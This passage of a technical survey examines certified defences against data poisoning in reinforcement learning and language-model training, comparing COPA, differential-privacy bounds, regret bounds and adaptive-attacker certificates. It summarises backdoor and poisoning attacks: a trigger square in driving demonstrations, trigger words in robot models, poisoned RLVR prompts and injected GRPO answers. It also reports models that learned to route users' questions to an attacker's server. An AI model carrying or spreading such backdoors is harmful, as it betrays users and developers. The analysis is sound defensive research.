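The third version picks the window length with the largest average lead at each step, so an attacker can also target the choice of window. In the same example, with one earlier state added, the policy first chooses a window of eight states. Poisoning two subpolicies gives a window of one state a larger average lead, and at that state wait wins by 5 to 1. The radius is 1, lower than with the fixed window.

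Voting over time can also certify the wrong action, and the radius doesn't reflect this. If a car has just appeared at state 7 and the right action is to wait, the votes from earlier states, when the road was empty, outvote that action.

### Following every reachable route

A certificate for total reward has to cover what happens after poisoning changes an action. Wu and colleagues do this by searching over the possible action sequences. For a given poisoning budget, they work out which actions could win the vote at the current state, try each one in a simulator, and repeat the calculation at every state that follows. The certified reward is the lowest total reward on any branch.

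Suppose that 20 subpolicies vote at a junction, with 13 for straight on, 5 for left and 2 for stop, and that ties go against any new action. Left needs five changes to win, and stop needs six. If the other votes on the route are at least as decisive, the certified reward for budgets up to 4 is the robot's reward on clean data, say 10 points. At a budget of 5, the search must also follow the left turn. The log contains few deliveries in that aisle, so the subpolicies there split 8, 7 and 5. Five changes can make any of the three actions win there, so the search must follow all three. If the worst route earns 3 points, the certified reward falls from 10 points at a budget of 4 to 3 points at a budget of 5.

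The test for whether an action can win is the same count used for a harmful token. Wu and colleagues proved that this test is exact for votes on the current state, but the other cases are harder.

| States in the vote | Radius for one action | Set of actions the attacker could elect |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | Exact | Exact |
| Fixed window | Exact | Sound, but finding the smallest valid set is NP-complete |
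| Window chosen at each step | Sound, with exactness an open question | Sound, with exactness an open question |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, because an attacker who wants to make the policy choose a specific action with the fewest changes must solve the same problem. This is weak reassurance, because any attack that fits the budget is enough, even if it doesn't use the fewest changes.

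Even where the action sets are exact, the reward bound may be pessimistic, because the search allows the attacker to poison one group of five subpolicies at the first junction and a different group at the next. A real attacker must sway every vote with the same five.

### Results on two games and a motorway

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator called Highway. They used DQN, which estimates the average future reward of each action, and QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of that reward. The table gives their results for 50 DQN subpolicies. The fixed window is four states long, and the variable window is at most five. A single policy trained on all the data scored 12.00 on Freeway, 97.60 on Breakout and 28.90 on Highway.

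| Environment | States in the vote | Average radius | Average reward, no poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Current | 16.78 | 10.95 |
| Freeway | Fixed window | 17.16 | 11.65 |
| Freeway | Variable window | 16.88 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | Current | 2.07 | 60.25 |
| Breakout | Fixed window | 1.92 | 14.95 |
| Breakout | Variable window | 1.55 | 45.00 |
| Highway | Current | 7.16 | 29.05 |
| Highway | Fixed window | 6.27 | 13.43 |
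| Highway | Variable window | 6.32 | 22.51 |

Adding up votes over a time window helps a little on Freeway, where the player mostly keeps moving forward. On Highway, the fixed window cuts the reward by more than half and also lowers the radius. The driver changes action at 55.5% of steps when voting uses only the current state, but at 26.05% with the fixed window, which is too rarely for the traffic. A developer should therefore check that good actions persist before adding up votes over time.

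These averages also hide the weakest steps. In a deterministic environment, an entire route is guaranteed not to change only up to the smallest radius of any step along it, just as the first unstable token limits a certified sentence.

The reward certificates cover short episodes because the search tree can grow exponentially. Wu and colleagues stopped at 400 steps on Freeway and 75 on Breakout, but ran Highway to its full 30 steps. With 50 DQN subpolicies voting on the current state, the clean rewards over those lengths were 4 on Freeway, 28.31 on Highway and 2 on Breakout, so a certificate for half the clean Breakout reward guarantees one point.

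The search also assumes that the environment has a fixed starting state and is deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one next state. The certificates for single actions do not need these assumptions, because they concern the votes at a given state, however the agent reached it. Both kinds of certificate require a short list of discrete actions, because 50 robot controllers that output slightly different motor torques would each vote for a different action.

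### A reward bound from private training

Liu and colleagues avoid both restrictions on reward certificates by training with differential privacy. For a transition budget, they clip gradients and add noise as in DP-SGD, treating each transition as one example. For a trajectory budget, their code trains a separate copy of the current model on each of several trajectories, clips each resulting change to the weights, averages the clipped changes and adds noise.

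Let J be the average total reward of an episode, taken over both the randomness of training and the randomness of the environment. Assume the reward lies between 0 and b, and let ε and δ be the privacy parameters for the whole group of changes in the budget. The definition of differential privacy gives, for any threshold t,

P(reward > t | clean) ≤ e^ε × P(reward > t | poisoned) + δ.

An average reward equals the area under the curve of P(reward > t) as t goes from 0 to b. Adding up both sides over that range therefore gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε × J(poisoned) + bδ, and rearranging gives the certificate:

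J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ).

With J(clean) = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.607 × 79.9, or about 48.5. The argument holds for any number of actions and does not require a deterministic environment. But ε must cover all the changes together. If 0.5 covered only one change, the basic group rule would give ε = 5 for ten changes, and the bound would fall below 1.

The developer has to estimate J(clean) by playing episodes. Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies, played ten episodes with each, and used a standard inequality to allow for sampling error. With 500 episodes and an error probability of 0.001, the allowance is 8.7% of b. In the example, this lowers the value used for J(clean) from 80 to 71.3 and the certified reward to about 43.2.

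That allowance is too small because the inequality assumes 500 independent samples, while the ten episodes played by each policy share one training run. If only the 50 training runs count as independent, the allowance is 27.6% of b and the certified reward in the example is about 31.7. Closing much of this gap would require more training runs, not just more episodes with the same policies.

#### Certificates for single actions

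The same training yields certificates for single actions. An action's score at a state is the share of possible training runs whose policy would choose it. The privacy parameters limit how far poisoning can lower the top-scoring action's score and raise another's, and the top action is certified if it would still score highest even in the worst case. The next table compares Liu and colleagues' results with their own run of COPA, which used 50 shards and votes on the current state. All figures are for DQN, with the noise level set so that both methods earn similar rewards, and the radii are measured in trajectories.

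| Game | Method | Average reward | Mean radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Private training | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Breakout | Private training | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |

Liu and colleagues describe their largest radii as about five times larger than COPA's. On Freeway the mean radius grows by a similar factor, but on Breakout it rises only from 6.6 to 7.6. COPA's largest radius on Breakout is the most that 50 shards can certify, so COPA might certify a larger radius with more shards.

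The private certificates have an error probability of 0.001 for each state separately. Over a Freeway episode of 2,000 steps, up to two certificates could be false on average. A claim about the whole episode would need a much smaller error probability at each step, and therefore more policies.

Most of the improvement on Freeway also depends on which definition of differential privacy the proof uses. The radius of 58.7 comes from Rényi differential privacy, a variant that tracks the accumulated effect of many noisy updates more closely. With the ordinary definition, the same noise level gives a mean radius of 0.7, well below COPA's. Liu and colleagues refer to group privacy to extend the guarantee from one change to many, but do not give the formula they used. The standard analysis of this kind of training covers adding or removing an item, so altering one would normally count as two changes.

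### Is 7% against 0.008% a fair comparison?

Liu and colleagues report that their method guarantees a performance drop of no more than 50% on Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for Wu and colleagues' COPA. On Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The percentages appear to come from datasets of very different sizes, so their ratios, about 900 on Freeway and 270 on Breakout, may not measure the real improvement. Liu and colleagues' Freeway log has 976 trajectories, while Wu and colleagues' has 121,892. In the smaller log, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory.

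| Game | Method | Trajectories in the log | Share poisoned | Number poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | about 10 |
| Freeway | Private training | 976 | 7.17% | about 70 |
| Breakout | COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | about 16 |
| Breakout | Private training | 3,648 | 2.05% | about 75 |

The improvement is still substantial when counted in trajectories, at about sevenfold on Freeway and fivefold on Breakout. But COPA's radius depends mainly on the number of shards and how well the policies trained on them agree, so dividing the radius by the size of a larger dataset makes it look worse without making the policy easier to poison.

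COPA gives a bound that is certain to hold, but only for the reward of one particular ensemble on one short, repeatable episode, whereas Liu and colleagues bound the average reward over training runs and full-length episodes, subject to sampling error. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same log, with the same episode length and the same rule for counting an altered trajectory.

Liu and colleagues' results for continuous actions have no baseline for comparison. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, their policies earned an average reward of 87.0 with a moderate amount of noise. The certified reward was 48.76 if an attacker changed 200 of the 2,000 trajectories, and 23.17 if the attacker changed 400.

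Theory suggests that no method can tolerate a large share of poisoned data on complicated tasks. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers problems where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features. If episodes have H steps and an attacker corrupts a share ε of the data (not the privacy parameter ε), no algorithm can guarantee an expected total reward within less than a constant times dHε of the best policy's. The bound grows with d because the attacker can concentrate all the poison on one kind of situation, raising the poisoned share there to about dε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives an algorithm whose loss from corruption nearly matches a lower bound of this kind.

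If each step earns at most one point, the best possible total is H, so the unavoidable loss is on the order of dεH. With ten features and 7% poison, that is 0.7H, up to the unknown constant. The result concerns the gap to the best policy, whereas a certificate compares the poisoned policy with the one that clean data would have produced. The result therefore gives a sense of scale but doesn't set a limit that applies directly to Freeway.

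### What a guaranteed average leaves open

If the developer's log is already poisoned, a reward certificate is much less useful than an action certificate, for the same reason that validity is less useful than stability. It shows only that policies trained on clean data would have earned at least the certified reward, while the developer wants to know whether they would have earned more. Liu and colleagues' inequality can partly answer this because it also gives an upper bound on the clean reward. With the parameters from the earlier example, if the developer's current policies average 40 points, policies trained on clean data could not have averaged more than 66.1.

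The average also covers many training runs, but the developer may deploy only one policy. A guaranteed average of 48.5 would still hold if half the runs earned 97 points and the other half earned none. Testing the chosen policy would reveal such a failure if the test included the situations in which the policy fails.

Rare disasters need a bound of their own. Imagine that deliveries earn an average of 80 points out of 100, but that a collision costs 1,000 points and happens in 0.5% of episodes. The clean average is then 75. Liu and colleagues' version of the bound for negative rewards guarantees 39.2 with the same ε and δ, a figure that doesn't show how many collisions to expect. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the collision itself does, because its probability can rise to at most

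1.65 × 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.92%.

This second bound uses the same training runs, so the developer only has to record collisions as well as rewards. However, estimating a clean collision rate as low as 0.5% takes many independent runs.

Both frameworks also assume that the reward measures the right thing. In Atari the score is part of the game, but a warehouse operator has to decide what to measure, and a robot certified to make a certain number of deliveries could still damage the shelves. If the operator estimates a policy's reward from the log instead of running the policy, an attacker who edits the log can corrupt the estimate too. Some attacks already depend on false rewards. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on offline reinforcement learning that attaches high rewards to the actions the attacker wants, so that the agent learns to prefer them. The attack poisons 5% of the data, half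 as much as the earlier attack the paper compares it with.

Finally, the reward bounds assume that the attacker is absent from the test environment. They suit attacks such as the one in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lowers the agent's reward without a trigger. A backdoor that relies on a trigger can leave the reward almost unchanged in ordinary tests.

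### Backdoors in policies that copy demonstrations

Behavioural cloning shows how large the difference can be. It trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the actions in expert demonstrations, without using rewards. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a simulated racing car that chooses among five actions. They pasted a 3-by-3-pixel red square into 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. They did not change the recorded actions, so every poisoned example still showed a correct decision.

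The poisoned policies earned an average reward of 838.99 in ordinary driving, and clean ones earned 841.28. When the red square appeared, the poisoned policies accelerated 96.45% of the time. In another test, the attacker could show the square at up to 100 moments. The average reward fell only from 832.74 to 794.96 when the attacker chose those moments at random. It fell to −4,731.69, with a large standard error of 1,178.56, when the attacker chose moments at which the policy was almost certain to take an action other than accelerating.

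A certificate for reward in ordinary driving could be correct for these policies and still miss the attack. With private training, the developer could instead estimate the clean policies' reward while the red square is present and apply the same inequality to that estimate. This works for any trigger and timing rule the developer can specify in advance. An unknown trigger is harder to certify against, because the developer would need to know how clean policies perform under the worst possible trigger.

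An action certificate can cover a trigger that is already in the camera image, but the number of poisoned frames is an obstacle here. If the attacker poisons 2.31% of frames at random, a drive of 1,000 frames contains about 23 poisoned ones. The attack therefore changes nearly every trajectory, and a trajectory certificate offers no protection. A transition budget fits the attack better, but 2.31% of a log the size of Liu and colleagues' is about 46,000 transitions, and the largest radius they certify is 200 transitions.

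Some attacks on robots need far fewer changes. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to place a Lego brick on a square. They added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones, each pairing a nonsense trigger word with a fixed arm position. The poisoned model succeeded about half the time on normal instructions, as did the unpoisoned model, but never when the instruction contained the trigger word. A single poisoned episode reduced success with the word to 6.7%. The word itself caused part of this drop, since it lowered even the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%.

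Partition and vote could certify the policy against three inserted episodes if seven policies voted unanimously. Each policy could train on about 46 demonstrations, but all seven would have to start from a trusted base model. The arm's joint angles are continuous, however, so the policies wouldn't agree exactly. A developer could instead use the median angle for each joint. Poisoning up to three of the seven policies cannot push the median outside the range of the seven original outputs. This rules out the attacker's fixed position only if that position is outside the range. The median of several sensible movements is also not always sensible. If three policies steer left around an obstacle, three steer right and one goes straight, the median movement hits the obstacle.

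The attacker may also want the robot to do something useful to them rather than fail. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, made a robot carry out a different task, such as picking up a cup instead of a bowl, whenever a particular object was in view. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations and succeeded in 86.4% of trials on one set of simulated tasks, while the robot completed its normal tasks in 95.2%. However, their attacker also controls the fine-tuning and trains separate sets of weights on clean and poisoned data. A poisoning certificate assumes that the developer runs the training code, so it doesn't apply to this attacker. When models were trained in the ordinary way on clean and poisoned data together, earlier attacks that poisoned 1% of the demonstrations succeeded in only 8% to 18% of trials on average across four models.

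A trigger can also depend on something the attacker didn't add to the scene. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which assumes that the attacker can modify 20% of the demonstrations, part of the trigger is the robot arm's starting pose. An otherwise clean test environment can contain that trigger by accident or never contain it, depending on how the tester positions the arm. A reward certificate for such a robot would need to specify the starting poses it covers.

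Certificates against tampering at test time can cover part of this gap. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole episodes of a vision-language-action model against an attacker who alters a limited region of the camera image. The method masks parts of the image and accepts only movements that stay consistent across the masks. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the altered region shows, so it should also cover a small visual trigger such as the red square. It would not cover a trigger word or a starting pose. The method also compares the policy only with its own predictions when the altered region is hidden, so any harm that poisoning causes without a visual trigger remains.

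## When the agent's own behaviour produces its training data

A warehouse robot that learns from last year's deliveries has a fixed log, so a certificate can be stated in terms of the number of changes to that log. In online reinforcement learning, the robot makes deliveries with its current policy, updates the policy from the results, and uses the new policy for the next deliveries. If an attacker adds one false reward for turning left on the first day, the robot turns left more often on the second day. The second day's log then differs from the one the robot would otherwise have recorded, and so does every later log.

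The usual definition of a budget does not work in the online case. With a fixed dataset, the clean version differs from the data in hand by at most k changes. Online, the clean log would describe deliveries that the robot never made. The two logs may differ in every line even if the attacker changed only one number, so a budget counted in log entries would have to be as large as the log.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models on data that included poisoned examples of sending the user's question to an attacker's server. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. At the start of that stage, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of answers. The server returned correct answers, so these rare attempts earned more reward than the model's own work, and training reinforced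 them. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on training prompts stayed at 0% for 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Another version of the model, fine-tuned with a smaller share of poison, did not develop this behaviour in 600 steps, so a modest difference in the early data led to almost entirely different later data.

### Counting what the attacker controls

The budget can instead count the sources of data that the attacker controls. *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020) treats each episode as an encounter with one user, and represents the user as a tree containing a response to every sequence of actions the agent might take. With 4 actions and 10 steps there are about a million sequences, and the agent sees the responses along only one of them. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) adds to this representation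 the user's rule for choosing rewards, which may depend on anything the learner has published so far.

Two training runs are then one change apart if they differ in one user's rules. Later users may receive different actions and respond differently as a result, but those differences don't count as changes because their rules are the same. If u₁ to u_K are the rules of K users and M(u₁, …, u_K) is the trained policy, a stability certificate with budget k guarantees that replacing up to k users' rules leaves the policy's output at x the same. This definition is clear even though nobody can write down a clean log.

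It also allows proofs based on differential privacy, with one adjustment. Ordinary differential privacy would require the agent's answers to a user to be nearly independent of that user, but *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) points out that a different prompt leads to a different response. Researchers therefore use joint differential privacy, which limits one user's influence on the final policy and on everyone else's episodes, but not on the actions in that user's own episode. This exception matters little for poisoning, since an attacker gains nothing by corrupting answers that only the attacker receives. The group bound from private training then applies, with users as the unit.

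In He's algorithm, the extra loss of reward due to privacy grows as K^(5/8) over K episodes, more slowly than the ordinary loss from learning, which grows as K^(3/4). But the ratio between them shrinks only as K^(-1/8), so after a million episodes the privacy term is still about 18% of the leading term, ignoring constants. The theory also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which isn't true of a language model. The definition also doesn't cover an attacker who controls several users and carries private answers from one episode into the next.

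A user is only one possible unit. The threat model has to name the one that fits the attacker.

| Unit | What one change covers | Who might control it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score for one step or one answer | Someone with brief access to the reward channel |
| Episode | Every state and reward in one episode | A user in a single session |
| Task | A prompt and its check, each time training uses them | A contributor to a public task set |
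| Grader | Every score it gives | Whoever trains or runs the judge |
| Environment | Every response from a simulator, website or tool | The operator of a server the agent can reach |
| Feedback giver | Everything one person or machine sends | A rater, or a computer that generates answers |

The choice greatly affects the budget. Suppose a language model makes five passes over 8,000 tasks and writes eight answers to each task on every pass. One false reward affects one answer, one poisoned task affects 40, and a corrupt grader affects all 320,000.

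### Attackers who watch the training run

An attacker may plan every change before training starts, or adapt the changes while watching the agent learn. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared the two approaches on small problems with 3 to 12 states, measuring how long the learner kept departing from the attacker's chosen policy. That time grew roughly exponentially with the number of states under the best fixed attack found, but only linearly under attacks that adapted to what the learner had learned so far.

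Adapting during training helps an attacker because training is partly random. If the attacker knew the random seeds and the environment's responses in advance, they could simulate the whole run and plan the same changes beforehand. A proof that fixes all the randomness and covers every possible sequence of changes therefore covers adaptive attackers. A proof that averages over the randomness may not, because an adaptive attacker sees each random outcome before choosing the next change. The threat model should specify what the attacker sees and when. For example, seeing the policy before an episode is less useful to an attacker than seeing the action the agent has just drawn from it.

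Some agents keep learning after training ends. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied a model that adjusts its behaviour using a record of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights. An attacker can mislead the model during use by putting false rewards in that record. Training the model against simulated attackers made it more robust than the standard algorithms they compared it with, but this experimental result does not certify its robustness. A certificate for the training data would not cover this attack, because the attacker doesn't alter that data.

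### A certificate against an adaptive attacker

In *Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning* (2024), Bose, Udell and colleagues developed a certificate of robustness to attackers who adapt, and applied it to estimating an average. Bose, Lessard and colleagues extended it to linear classifiers in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025). They describe it as the first general framework of its kind, as far as they know.

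At each step, the learner receives a data point z and updates its weights from θ to θ′ = F(θ, z). With a fixed probability ε, the point comes from an attacker who sees the weights and the whole history and can pick any point in an allowed set. Otherwise, it comes from a fixed clean distribution. Training is then a dynamical system that the attacker partly controls, and the attacker faces a reinforcement learning problem in which the weights are the state, the poisoned point is the action, and the harm ℓ(θ) is the reward. The attacker aims to maximize the long-run average harm.

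For any function λ of the weights, that average is at most the largest value, over all weights θ and all allowed poisoned points, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ).

Over a long run, the changes in λ add up to its last value minus its first. Divided by the number of steps, this difference goes to zero as long as λ stays bounded. The long-run average harm therefore equals the average of the whole expression, which can't be higher than the expression's largest value. Any such λ gives a valid upper bound on the average harm, but it is hard to find one that gives a low bound.

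Suppose a program estimates a quantity whose true average is 0 by moving its estimate θ 1% of the way towards each new number. The clean numbers have a variance of 1. An attacker supplies 5% of the numbers and can send anything from −10 to 10. The harm is the squared error, θ². With λ(θ) = 91.5θ², the attacker's worst choice for a positive θ is 10, and the expression comes to

−0.821θ² + 0.906θ + 0.054.

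Its largest value is 0.304, and negative estimates give the same result by symmetry. No attack strategy, even an adaptive one, can push the average squared error above 0.304. Always sending 10 produces an error of about 0.279, so the certified bound is close to the true worst case in this example.

Bose and colleagues computed such bounds for two-class image problems with 1% to 5% poisoning, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certified bound. They also certified a simple reward model, in which a linear model learned to predict human ratings of helpfulness from numerical representations of each prompt and response produced by BERT, a pretrained language model. The certificates were useful for choosing training settings, since some combinations of step size and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) were far more vulnerable than others.

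The framework is still far from usable on a language model's training pipeline. Finding the largest value over all possible weights is feasible for a linear model but not for a network with billions of weights, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. The allowed set also has to be small enough to give a useful bound, and free text has no limit comparable to capping a number at 10.

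In this threat model, chance determines which points the attacker can poison. If the probability is 1% for each point, a run of 10,000 contains 100 poisoned points on average, but the attacker can't place them all at the start, when they might do the most damage. The guarantee also covers only average harm over a long run, so the model the developer finally deploys could be worse than average.

In these examples, only the poison reacts to the learner. The clean data come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the weights, whereas in online reinforcement learning they also change with the policy, which adds a second difficulty. The argument with λ would still hold in that case, but the developer would have to know how the environment responds to every policy that training could reach.

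### Regret bounds that grow with corruption

A separate line of theory lets the agent gather its own data. It measures regret, the total reward the agent misses during training compared with the best possible policy. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) proved regret bounds that hold when an attacker can change the rewards and the environment's responses to actions in C episodes. Before each episode, the attacker sees the policy the agent has committed to and everything observed so far. The agent doesn't know C or which episodes are corrupted.

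Their algorithm runs several learners side by side, each training on a smaller random share of the episodes than the one before. If 8 episodes are corrupt, a learner that trains on an eighth of all episodes receives about one of them. That learner's estimates are slow to improve but hard to mislead, so it restricts the actions that the faster learners may take. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the regret is at most about

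(C + 1) × (√(SAT) + AS(C + S)),

times a power of H and some logarithms. A second version of the bound replaces the square root with a smaller term when the best actions are clearly better than the rest. Some loss is unavoidable, because an attacker can cost the agent all H steps of reward in each corrupt episode.

Later work improved how the bound depends on the attack. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the size of the changes to rewards and transitions instead of counting corrupted episodes, so a slightly altered reward uses little of the budget. In their bound, the corruption term is added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Lykouris and colleagues note that this method is computationally inefficient. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*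 (2026) proves a bound for policy optimisation, the family that includes PPO, when the learner sees the rewards of all actions. This bound grows only with the square root of C, apart from terms that don't depend on C.

These results also depend on what the attacker sees. In linear bandits, a simpler problem in which each action immediately yields a reward, a weak attacker sets the corruption for every action before the learner draws one, while a strong attacker sets it after seeing the action drawn. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret against the strong attacker grows as √T + dC, where d is the number of features and C is the total corruption. No algorithm can improve on the dC term by more than logarithmic factors.

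#### Why a regret bound doesn't certify a trained agent

A bound on how far an agent falls below the best possible policy also limits how far it falls below a cleanly trained agent, since the clean agent can't beat the best policy. This may be stronger than a certificate needs, and the figures are very loose because the bound includes everything the agent loses while learning, even when there is no attack.

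A small problem might have 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, 10 of them corrupt. Leaving out a constant factor, Lykouris and colleagues' full formula gives a regret bound of more than 100 billion points for this problem. The agent could lose at most 10 million, since each of its 10 million steps earns at most 1. The theorem describes how regret grows in very long runs and gives no useful bound for this one.

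Even low regret wouldn't guarantee that the final policy behaves well. Suppose the agent misses only 10,000 of those 10 million points. It could miss them all in 1,000 episodes with no reward, and the final policy could produce one of those episodes. Deploying a policy picked at random from the run limits the expected loss to 0.01 points per episode, but this is again an average. If a backdoor's trigger doesn't appear during training, the behaviour it would cause adds nothing to the regret, however harmful that behaviour is.

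These guarantees also hold only for particular algorithms. A developer who trains a neural network with PPO can't apply a theorem about a different algorithm, or one that requires a short list of states, which text doesn't provide.

### When an attacker can poison rewards cheaply

Regret bounds describe how much harm a given amount of corruption can do. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies how much corruption an attacker needs to make the agent follow a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker sees each state, action and reward and can alter the reward before the agent receives it. Corruption here is the total amount by which the attacker alters rewards.

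The attack exploits the agent's ability to learn. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the agent follows the target policy and changes it when the agent does anything else, so that the target looks best. An agent that learns well soon stops deviating, which leaves the attacker few rewards to change. Over T episodes, the total change to the rewards can therefore grow more slowly than T, for example in proportion to √T. At that rate, the total over a million episodes is about a thousand times some constant, rather than a million times.

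This attack works only if some false reward function makes the target policy look best. In a linear MDP, rewards and transitions are linear in the features of each state and action, so the attacker can't set every reward independently. For example, suppose a robot can take one of three delivery routes, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Under any linear reward, the third route earns exactly the average of the other two, so the attacker can't make it look better than both. If each route had its own feature, the attacker could lower the rewards of the first two without changing the third's.

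Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a test. They use a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably, to look for a false reward function. The function must leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged and make each of the target's actions better than every alternative by the largest possible margin. If that margin is positive, forcing the target policy on any agent whose average regret shrinks to zero takes little total change to the rewards. If it isn't, they call the environment intrinsically robust for that target, and the total change required grows in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard algorithm with no defence.

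A developer could use this test before training to check whether a different set of features would make a dangerous policy harder to induce, but the result doesn't certify the trained agent. An attack whose cost grows in proportion to T may still be feasible, because the theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality. The test also covers only one complete target policy at a time, or a set of policies that visit the same states, while an attacker may need only one bad action. To apply the test to realistic environments, the researchers first learned a linear approximation. The resulting predictions matched the attacks they tried, but they caution that the original environment may have no guarantee.

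### Language models trained on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is online too, since the language model trains on its own answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the incorrect ones less likely.

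Sanderson and colleagues tested DPO and PPO but left out GRPO because they consider it essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction. GRPO uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. The researchers also assume that training takes place in one location on trusted computers. Their argument is correct, but it rules out only one route of attack. An attacker could still target the tasks, the grader, the answers, the tools or the starting model.

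*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the tasks used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The attackers left the grader unchanged but added 200 poisoned prompts, written so that a harmful answer could earn full marks while a refusal earned none. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers when the trigger was present rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Scores on ordinary tasks and safety without the trigger barely differed from those after clean training.

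The researchers report that 200 poisoned prompts are enough regardless of dataset size. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding for pretraining, but the three main task sets contained 8,000 to 13,000 examples, a much narrower range than in the pretraining experiments.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked the answers used for training without changing the tasks or the grader. In decentralised GRPO, several computers write answers, share them, and train on the pooled set. In the main experiments, an attacker controlled one computer in four and used it to send answers that were correct but also contained something unwanted, such as an irrelevant phrase or a call to an untrusted code library. Because GRPO gives a whole answer one score, the unwanted part received the same credit as the correct solution. The models on the other computers were inserting the phrase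 in almost all their answers within 40 rounds of training, and the code attack succeeded more than half the time.

The three results are compatible once each attacker's reach is clear. The table adds the attack by Lai and colleagues.

| Work | What the attacker controls | What stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues on GRPO | Preference labels, which GRPO doesn't use | Tasks, grader and computers |
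| Guo and colleagues | 200 tasks | Grader and computers |
| Blagoev and colleagues | A quarter of the shared answers | Tasks and grader |
| Lai and colleagues | Some fine-tuning examples and an outside server | Tasks, grader and training code |

Lai and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning data as unmodified, which is true of the prompts and checks. But the attacker's server answered the model's queries throughout training, and its replies ended up in answers that the model learned from. A threat model should therefore list every outside service that the model can reach during training, as well as the prompts and checks.

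The server can influence a model's answers even when the model doesn't contact it. When the server's replies included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B went from mentioning the brand in 7% of its answers to new questions about printers to mentioning it in 68%, including when it didn't contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation but learned to send its questions to the server.

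#### Checking where answers come from

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks the probability that the shared model assigns to each token in an answer, and the other uses a language model to judge the answer. Together they stopped every attack except one that taught models to write needlessly long answers.

Cryptographic checks are another option. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which validators confirm that each answer came from the correct version of the model. This prevents a malicious computer from submitting text produced some other way, but on its own it doesn't prevent the computer from choosing which of the model's answers to submit. In the long-answer attack, the malicious computer sampled many answers from the model and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward.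 These answers came from the model, so they would pass the check. A protocol would also have to fix the random seed for each answer, so that the computer couldn't choose among several.

#### Noise in the grader is different from an attack

Graders also make errors that no attacker caused. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors using J, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. When J is positive, errors mostly slow learning, but when J is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors matched this analysis.

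By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks with wrong reference answers did clearly worse than models trained on clean tasks, and that five newer variants of GRPO offered no significant protection. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because random errors vary from one answer to the next and partly cancel out, while a wrong reference answer penalises the correct solution every time the prompt comes up.

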